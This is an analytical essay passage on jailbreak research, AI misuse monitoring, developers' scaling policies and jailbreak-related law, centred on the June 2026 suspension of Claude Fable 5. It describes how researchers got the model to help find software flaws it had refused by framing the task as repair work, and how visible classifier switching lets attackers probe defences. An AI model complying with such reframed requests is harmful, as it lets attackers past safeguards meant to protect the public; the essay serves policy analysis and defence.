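Greenblatt's plan for cybercrime is different, because a company can't easily remove hacking ability from a general-purpose model that also writes software. He assumed that AI would mostly make hacking cheaper, and that keeping the damage below $100 million might mean stopping criminals from making more than about 100,000 queries. Cheap monitors would check every query, stronger ones would check a sample and any queries that looked suspicious, and people would audit perhaps one query in 10,000. If estimated damage rose too far, the company would start checking users' identities.

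This half has held up poorly. Greenblatt limited the assumption to models that aren't hugely superhuman, but by 2026 models were fast enough to make it doubtful. Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its Mythos model needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. When one short session can produce a working attack, a company can't wait to detect a pattern over thousands of queries.

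O'Gara's main reply was that if monitors are easy to fool, the company has to pay people to read more. Besides his estimate for a chatbot subscription, he estimated the cost for a service the size of Google Search, with about 3 trillion searches a year. Having people check every query at one cent each would cost $30 billion, about two-thirds of his estimate of the search business's annual profit. He accepted that the models of 2023 could probably meet Greenblatt's 5% standard, but he expected attacks to improve and noted that nobody had publicly built or tested such a system.

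Greenblatt didn't dispute that more robust models and monitors would help considerably, but he disagreed that robustness was necessary. His proposal could be tested. Red teams of biologists and language-model specialists would try about 50 varied bioterrorism queries, and they should have a very high chance of being caught. He also suggested an automated system that reads jailbreaking forums, tries the jailbreaks posted there, and turns them into training data for the monitors. So his plan, which is meant to work without jailbreak-proof models, still needs people who find jailbreaks, but it doesn't need a long academic programme to make the models themselves robust.

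He also thought that most people could do more good by working on the risk that AI systems might seize power for themselves than on misuse through a company's servers. Serious misuse would be a huge threat to a company's business, so companies have their own reasons to prevent it. If they would have paid for the work anyway, the safety researchers who did it early gained some time, but the protection itself would probably have come without them.

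### What the companies built

Anthropic's safeguards since 2025 look much like Redwood's proposal. The company makes a similar assumption about attackers, expecting them to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It is less confident in its protection against threats that need only a little help, which are also the weak point in Redwood's calculations.

| | Redwood Research's plan | Anthropic's safeguards, 2025–2026 |
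|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology knowledge | Keep it out of the main model and offer it in a separate one | Keep it in one underlying model and restrict what most users can get from it |
| Vetting | Everyone who uses the biology model | Users who want the classifiers lifted |
| Suspicious requests | Refuse them or pass them to a weaker model | Block them, or since Fable 5 pass many of them to a weaker model |
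| Later checks | Experts read the most suspicious queries | Stronger classifiers run afterwards, and the company keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days |
| A new jailbreak | Ban the user and retrain the monitors | Adjust the classifiers, often within 1 to 10 days |
| Robustness needed | Roughly that of GPT-4 or Claude 2 | Classifiers that withstand long attacks by skilled people |

The Fable 5 launch in June 2026 brought the two closer. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, much as Redwood had suggested for moderately suspicious queries. Cyber defenders and infrastructure companies approved by Anthropic get Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology restrictions but not the cyber ones. Its *System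 Card* (2026) for the next versions, dated September, describes the same two-tier release. OpenAI also limits unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios.

Much of Anthropic's deployed system consists of measures that nobody needed a jailbreak paper to think of. Identity checks come from banking, where the phrase "know your customer" originated, and layered defence is ordinary security practice, so Anthropic could have adopted both without copying Redwood.

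The two differ in the last row of the table because they handle suspicious requests differently, as the row on those requests shows. Redwood's preferred monitor works quietly, so attackers learn that they have failed only when they lose access. Anthropic's classifiers intervene during the conversation, and Fable 5 tells users when it has switched models. This stops dangerous answers before anyone reads them and lets honest customers know why an answer seems weaker. But it also shows attackers at once whether a trick worked, so they can try another. Greenblatt mentioned this drawback when he suggested passing queries to a weaker model. A classifier that gives attackers this much feedback has to be hard to fool, and jailbreak researchers work on making classifiers harder to fool.

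Defenders of jailbreak research can therefore fairly claim credit for much of the strength of the live classifiers, but very little for the vetting, the data retention or the two-tier release. They can't claim that the research produced the consistently refusing model O'Gara originally asked for, since Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to get through.

Even the classifiers' contribution is hard to separate from the effect of plain caution. At launch, Anthropic sent most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model because it wanted to release quickly. A filter that blocks nearly everything on a subject can be simple, because an attacker has to disguise the whole topic and not just the dangerous part. But it also blocks legitimate requests from students, doctors and biologists. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that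 cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. A narrower filter has to distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones on the same subject, even when an attacker is trying to disguise them. If better classifiers made that possible, part of their benefit was more access for legitimate users.

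## Whether resisting universal jailbreaks became a condition of release

The defenders' third premise is that developers had to show resistance to universal jailbreaks before releasing their most capable models. A company can set this condition for itself and rewrite it if it becomes inconvenient, or a government can set it and fine companies that ignore it. Most rules that mention jailbreaks were written by companies for themselves. Whether these rules were binding depends on what the company stood to lose by breaking them and whether it ever gave anything up to comply.

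### Thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), a blog post from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. These frameworks mostly work by if-then commitments, in which the company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its policy, it recalled that it had hoped to compel its staff to treat safeguards as requirements for launch. The weak point is that the company itself decides whether its model has the dangerous ability.

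Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. If Anthropic couldn't show that a new model was comfortably below this threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 had one standard for protecting the model from theft and another, the Deployment Standard, for protecting it from misuse.

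The Deployment Standard had seven criteria, including mapping the threats, building several layers of defence, vetting trusted users and covering models that partner companies serve. The red-teaming criterion is the closest to a jailbreak test. It required Anthropic to demonstrate that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. In a footnote, Anthropic left the hours of red teaming and the pass mark open, reasoning that the right bar depended on how well it could monitor and repair its defences. It also conceded there that a model might never pass if its developer released the weights.

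### How Anthropic read its own standard

None of the seven criteria mentions universal jailbreaks. Anthropic set that target in its May 2025 safeguards report, where it acknowledged that people could reasonably read the standard in other ways. It undertook to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and it thought the most likely was a publicly known universal jailbreak that left the model's abilities largely intact. It rejected as disproportionate two stricter readings, which would have required protection against every path to harm or safeguards that never failed.

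Anthropic also set a limit on how often it would tolerate public universal jailbreaks, expecting them to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At that rate, an attacker could have a working public jailbreak on as many as 20 days of a 100-day project. Anthropic thought the real risk was smaller, since jailbreaks usually make a model's answers worse, and it said it would consider more burdensome remedies if they turned up far more often. The condition required universal jailbreaks to be hard to find and short-lived, but not absent.

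The evidence that Opus 4 met even this condition was incomplete. The largest red-teaming exercises had tested earlier classifiers. Anthropic's production classifiers were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and the company warned that they might therefore be less robust. Anthropic tested the new system with its own staff, outside partners and automated checks. In one of these checks, the new classifiers caught 98.3% of a collection of attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system. This result is encouraging, but known attacks are easier to stop than new ones.

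Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that the company had met it. Under the policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, but they did not need approval from either.

### Why Claude Opus 4 got the protections early

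Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, and described the decision as proactive. It had judged the ordinary protections sufficient for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that the next one might need more. Adopting the safeguards early would let Anthropic refine them before they were required, and it might remove or adjust them if later tests showed the model was below the threshold.

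The word "proactive" slightly understates how binding the policy was. If Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had reached the threshold, it had to apply ASL-3 protections, so it had little choice once it had doubts. But Anthropic itself decided how much doubt was too much. If it had judged the evidence on Opus 4 good enough, as it had with Sonnet 3.7, nobody outside the company could have overruled it.

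The work had begun long before. The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for access controls, live classifiers, slower and stronger monitors, and a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks. Anthropic labelled the plan non-binding, but it resembles what the company switched on seven months later. This is decent evidence that the threshold shaped what engineers built, though it does not show that the company would have held back Opus 4 if the classifiers had failed.

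Anthropic did not later confirm that the threshold had mattered. In February 2026 it reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but that the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished. A precautionary rule is meant for this kind of doubt, but defenders of jailbreak research should still be careful about describing ASL-3 as a barrier against a proven danger.

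Anthropic deliberately limited the measures to CBRN threats and did not intend them to stop narrow jailbreaks or block single, commonly available facts. Cyberattacks were on a watch list for "ongoing assessment", with no threshold and no required safeguard.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced much of this structure when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its main reason. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and it would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. It also doubted that a single company could meet the standards it had sketched for later levels, citing a RAND report on the theft of model weights that describes the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

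Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, the company still plans to maintain "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", along with access controls, red teaming and bug bounties. The changelog lists four updates since February, none of which changed this plan.

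Under version 2.2, if Anthropic fell short of ASL-3, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance, and if those failed, it had to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. Version 3.4 includes no stated penalty for falling short. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even its unilateral commitments.

The benchmark is also tied to classifiers from 2025. Attackers improve, so a system exactly as robust as those classifiers could protect less against the attackers of 2027. Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting a second, more useful test, which requires a strong case that its measures are hard to circumvent "reliably, sustainably" by jailbreaking. But Anthropic lists that test among its recommendations for the industry and declines to guarantee that it will meet it against attackers who keep adapting.

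The larger retreat concerns more dangerous models. Version 3.4 has a higher threshold for AI that could substitute for the few experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic recommends that even well-funded groups should be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably, but it plans only to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. It has not promised to meet the stricter standard before release. The February rewrite also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks, along with the references to cyber operations.

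Two clauses could still require a delay. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it promises to match them. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether either clause applies.

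### Whether the old promise was ever firm

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, thought the old arrangement distorted judgement. As Williams and Freund summarise the argument, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very burdensome measures or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. He also thinks people don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments well.

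Jailbreaks don't fit that view well. Anthropic lists the classifiers as a success of the old policy, saying it built increasingly accurate ones, at a reasonable cost, to comply with the ASL-3 standard. The firm commitment seems to have worked here because the target was hard but reachable. Karnofsky's complaint is much stronger against targets that no company knew how to reach, such as keeping model weights safe from the best state hackers.

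The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regards the rewrite as a broken promise. He writes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and objects that people relied on the earlier language. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that anyone who read the policy would see them. Mowshowitz argues that employees who spoke this way won the company trust it had not earned. He does credit Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, and he doesn't argue that it should have paused just because it had once said it would.

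Williams and Freund were hostile to the rewrite at first but ended up mildly in favour. They had never thought a pause likely, and they point out that, from its second version onwards, the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They would rather have an honest account of what the company will do, with regular public reports on risk, than a promise it would abandon under pressure. They also say that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework".

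The change made little practical difference for jailbreaks, though Mowshowitz is right that a condition with no consequence is hardly a condition. Anthropic kept the classifiers, and the clause that might have forced it to withdraw a model without them had never been triggered. Version 2.2 had said that such steps "should rarely be necessary" because less drastic substitutes would nearly always be available.

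### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI can deploy a model rated High in a category such as biology or cybersecurity only if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. An internal group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. They judge how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough.

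OpenAI first applied the High rating for biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm but chose to act as though it could, reasoning much as Anthropic had two months earlier. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold.

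The 2025 framework also has an escape clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The company's conduct is better evidence than the framework's text. OpenAI used hundreds of thousands of chip-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would be strange if the results had no bearing on the release.

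Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a "critical capability level" that concerns misuse. A corporate governance body has to approve the safety case before general release. As with the other two companies, the requirement applies only once the company decides that a model has reached the level.

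Google fits the defenders' premise least well of the three. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro with a random search. This does not necessarily mean Google breached its framework, because the model may not have reached a critical level, and a jailbreak counted as universal in their tests if it worked in just one of five domains. But the model was on the market, as was xAI's Grok 4.5, which did worse in the same tests. Resistance to universal jailbreaks was therefore not an industry-wide condition of release.

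### Releases that changed

A rule that has never changed a release may just describe what the company would have done anyway. Anthropic most clearly waited for safeguards in the roughly two months between giving Claude Mythos Preview to a small group and offering Claude Fable 5 to everyone. The main danger was hacking, which the Responsible Scaling Policy had stopped mentioning in February. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because its leaders thought they should. No threshold required it, although version 2.2 of the policy had suggested considering phased releases for models with advanced cyber abilities.

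The general release was also narrower than it might have been, because Fable 5 at first passed most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Version 2.2 had listed this measure as a stopgap for a company whose ASL-3 safeguards were not ready. This option helps explain why delays are rare, since a developer that doesn't trust its classifiers can ship on time by blocking more requests. Much of the burden of unready safeguards then falls on biologists and doctors.

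OpenAI has made similar but smaller adjustments. It launched GPT-5.3-Codex in its own products first, while it worked on safely letting outside developers build the model into their software. In July 2025 it postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests. That delay concerned what the model could do without safeguards, because jailbreaks and other flaws can't be patched in a model that users run themselves.

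In November 2026 Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this on what the company expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. One of the plans attached to that threshold concerned jailbreaks and required Anthropic to develop internal red teaming that finds more than all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September on its biological weapons classifiers.

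On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier, and in April had made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Mowshowitz had written that he would admit to being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. A few days is too short to settle that, and the announcement covers safety and security generally and does not mention jailbreaks as the cause. The pause does count against the assumption that only a binding rule could make a company stop.

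### What the law asks for

The European Union comes closest to making resistance to jailbreaks a legal duty. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially and reduce systemic risks. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, but the chapter does not specify how robust they must be. Signatories also commit to deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable before putting a model on the market, which makes the code an if-then policy backed by a regulator.

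Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. xAI had therefore accepted the code's language about jailbreaks and was selling Grok 4.5 when Timm and colleagues found dozens of universal jailbreaks in it. They published their tests in July 2026, the month before the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine companies for breaching these duties.

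California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't set a required level of robustness, so a company's obligations on jailbreaks depend largely on what it promises in its framework. The state's attorney general could enforce those voluntary promises, at least until the company published an amended framework with its reasons for the change.

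Anthropic says that it meets the new laws through public documents including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and in version 3.4 it describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and not designed to be comprehensive. The promise about classifiers therefore isn't automatically a legal obligation, even in California, but it becomes one to the extent that the company repeats it in the document it files under the law.

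New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect at the start of 2027, requires much the same as California's SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have considered whether a model with a known universal jailbreak was fit for release. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

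At the federal level, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators Anthropic had already accepted, who are outside examiners with access like an employee's. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those could include a jailbreak test, but the steps announced so far do not. In the same essay, Amodei lists testing and auditing among the principles he wants in future legislation, which suggests that federal law does not already require them.

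### Who could enforce each rule

| Rule | What it asks about jailbreaks | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | ASL-3 safeguards for any model it could not clear, which the company read as making universal jailbreaks rare and short-lived | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Classifiers no weaker than the first ones | The same two officers, under pressure from staff and public reports |
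| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind's framework | An approved safety case once a model reaches a critical level | A governance body inside Google |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Safeguards robust to attack, with jailbreaking given as an example | The European Commission, through fines |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the company's published framework promises | The state attorney general, through civil penalties |
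| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from 2027 | The state attorney general |
| White House accord | No jailbreak test among the steps announced so far | Nobody by law, though the companies' outside auditors could expose a failure |

Anthropic has added some checks on its own decisions. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the board has to approve changes to the policy. An outside reviewer examines about once a year whether the company followed the procedures, but not how robust its safeguards are, so a company could pass with complete reports and weak classifiers. The board and the Trust must also approve a risk report when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being no safer. None of these people can make the company meet a particular standard of robustness.

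Only the European rule both refers explicitly to jailbreaks and lets an outside body punish a failure. The power to impose fines was not due to begin until August 2026, more than a year after Anthropic and OpenAI had started using classifiers to guard against biological misuse. The companies therefore can't have built the classifiers because of fines already in force, although the prospect of regulation may have helped. For those two companies, resistance to universal jailbreaks was a condition of release in the sense that they had announced it, organised their work around it and would have been embarrassed to drop it. Governments can also act outside these rules. In June 2026 a government order suspended Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, after Anthropic had decided the model was safe enough to release.

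## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had used. It also released Claude Mythos 5, which was less restricted, to a few vetted partners. By Friday night both were offline because the US government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic had expected attacks, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own staff, outside organisations and the US and British governments had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

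### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass within days of the launch, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did that day. He added that the hacking ability of every leading model worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

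The two accounts of Friday differ, and both come from anonymous sources with a side to defend. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, issued the formal order at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut everyone off.

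No government had used export controls this way before. The Commerce Department relied partly on its power over emerging technologies and partly on a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised three times since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

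### The return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for certain trusted partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the behaviour Amazon's researchers had found.

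Lutnick said on X that he based the decision to lift the controls on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording doesn't show how serious he thought the original bypass had been. Reuters saw his letter to Anthropic, and DW, which carried the story, lists the company's promise to detect and address security risks proactively among the reasons for lifting the controls.

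### What the bypass produced

In its first statement, Anthropic said that a narrow bypass had turned up a few minor software flaws, all of them already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. On 30 June, after reviewing the findings with the government and Amazon, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic ran the same task on eight less capable models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the same demonstration.

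Amazon has not published the research or confirmed that it did any, so outsiders rely on accounts from people who have read it. Anthropic showed the paper to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of security flaws, and she describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the site of her company, Luta Security. The researchers used open-source code with publicly listed flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs.

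Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, arguing that defenders need to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. But the model gave help that it had first refused to give, which is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the help was of little use. Moussouris herself told the *Washington Examiner* that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails" (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

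Other press reports, which Mayer Brown summarises, describe a much more dangerous method that opened up unrestricted hacking abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Moussouris found no previously unknown flaws in real code in the paper. Her account deserves more weight because she had read the paper, although she was already a critic of export controls on security tools.

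### The government's reasons

Neither Moussouris's reading nor Anthropic's tests quite settle the matter, because trying a technique only on flaws that weaker models can also find doesn't show whether it would work on harder ones. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On that view, the abilities behind the safeguards matter more than what the bypass produced. That was a good reason to test the technique quickly on harder targets, but a weaker reason to withdraw the model. Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks would get through, and finding one narrow example revealed little about whether anyone could reach the dangerous abilities.

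*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, leaves open how severe the jailbreak was. It attributes the order to Anthropic's failure to fix the jailbreak at once and disable access in the meantime, which is close to the government's account. A source familiar with officials' thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic's side says the 90-minute deadline left little time to do either.

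CNAS also points to a result in Fable 5's model card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. The UK's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but it makes the government's unease easier to understand.

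Some officials complained instead that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the government could set up a clearinghouse to review new models, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. President Trump had ordered the review scheme only a week before the launch, and it was voluntary. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection.

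Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad before anyone found a jailbreak. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The jailbreak probably triggered the order but was not the only reason for it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique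 threat*.

### The safety margin

Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic set Fable 5's cyber classifiers. In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited uses include ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, are normal work for security professionals but look the same when a criminal does them. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other tools can already find. Benign uses include debugging and patching.

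The company wants to block the first two groups. If it set the classifiers to block only those requests, every small error would let something dangerous through. It therefore sets them to also block many low-risk requests and some benign ones, and calls this the safety margin. Fable 5's safety margin was much wider than any earlier model's.

The margin also helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100. A criminal request scores 80, but the attacker's disguise lowers its score to 50. A classifier that blocks everything above 60 would let the disguised request through. One that blocks everything above 30 would stop it, but would also stop every harmless request that scores between 30 and 60.

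Anthropic argues that the jailbreaks people had reported in Fable 5 reached only into this margin. That claim fits the flaw-finding in Amazon's research well, but it fits the exploit code less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses it means to block. The company answers that much weaker models could write the same code, which is a good argument that the output did little harm but doesn't show that the safeguard worked as intended.

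The margin also made an incident like this more likely. Other models could find the same flaws without a bypass, so nobody would have reported that as a jailbreak. If officials treat every bypass as serious, a developer that blocks more than it needs to will have more bypasses to explain, which gives companies a reason to block less. Moussouris expects the opposite, that US developers will make their safeguards oversensitive so that the government doesn't single them out next.

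### Scoring a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving vetted organisations access to Mythos. Raters using the scale score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raters judge | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
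| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or attack types |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a finder who keeps it confidential | Already public |

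The first axis concerns hacking skill and the third concerns skill with language models, so a jailbreak can be easy to use without helping an expert hacker. Capability gain is also lower if the model gives many wrong answers along with the right ones, because the attacker must then know enough to tell them apart.

Raters add up the scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters may raise the resulting level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, they stop and record CJS-0.

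That last rule determines the rating in Anthropic's Log4Shell example. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, a jailbroken model that found it would score high on capability gain, so the raters would go on to the other three axes. If the technique worked only on this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, but raters could still raise the final level because the flaw was new, critical and present in widely used software. If a model gives the same output today, capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works the first time. Without the stopping rule, a jailbreak that added no capability could still score points for being easy to use and well known.

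Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that the appendix also gives examples at both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack scores CJS-4, while a textbook example of a common attack on databases scores CJS-0.

If Anthropic's tests on weaker models were sound, the Amazon finding would also score CJS-0. That is convenient for the company that proposed the scale, though Amazon was one of the partners. Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is sensible, but the rule has two weaknesses. First, the score depends on which targets the testers choose, and easy targets tend to produce a zero. Second, the baseline includes other companies' models. If a rival sells an equally capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 just as helpful to criminals scores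 zero. Each developer could excuse its own failures by pointing to someone else's. The rule is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a poor test of whether the public is protected.

CNAS proposes rating jailbreaks on four axes. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, roughly match breadth, capability gain and discoverability in Anthropic's scale. The fourth, depth, has no direct equivalent there and measures whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. CNAS would also have the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reproduce each attack and try it on other companies' models. The government would then choose a proportionate response, such as a patch, identity checks or, at the extreme, cutting off public access. If officials had followed this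 process in June, they would probably have asked for a patch.

Anthropic was already using the new terms in September, when it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak in Fable 5.1, the next version. This is a weaker assurance than finding no universal jailbreak, because a universal method that took months to find and great skill to use would score lower on two axes and might not be rated critical.

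### A narrow jailbreak with a large effect

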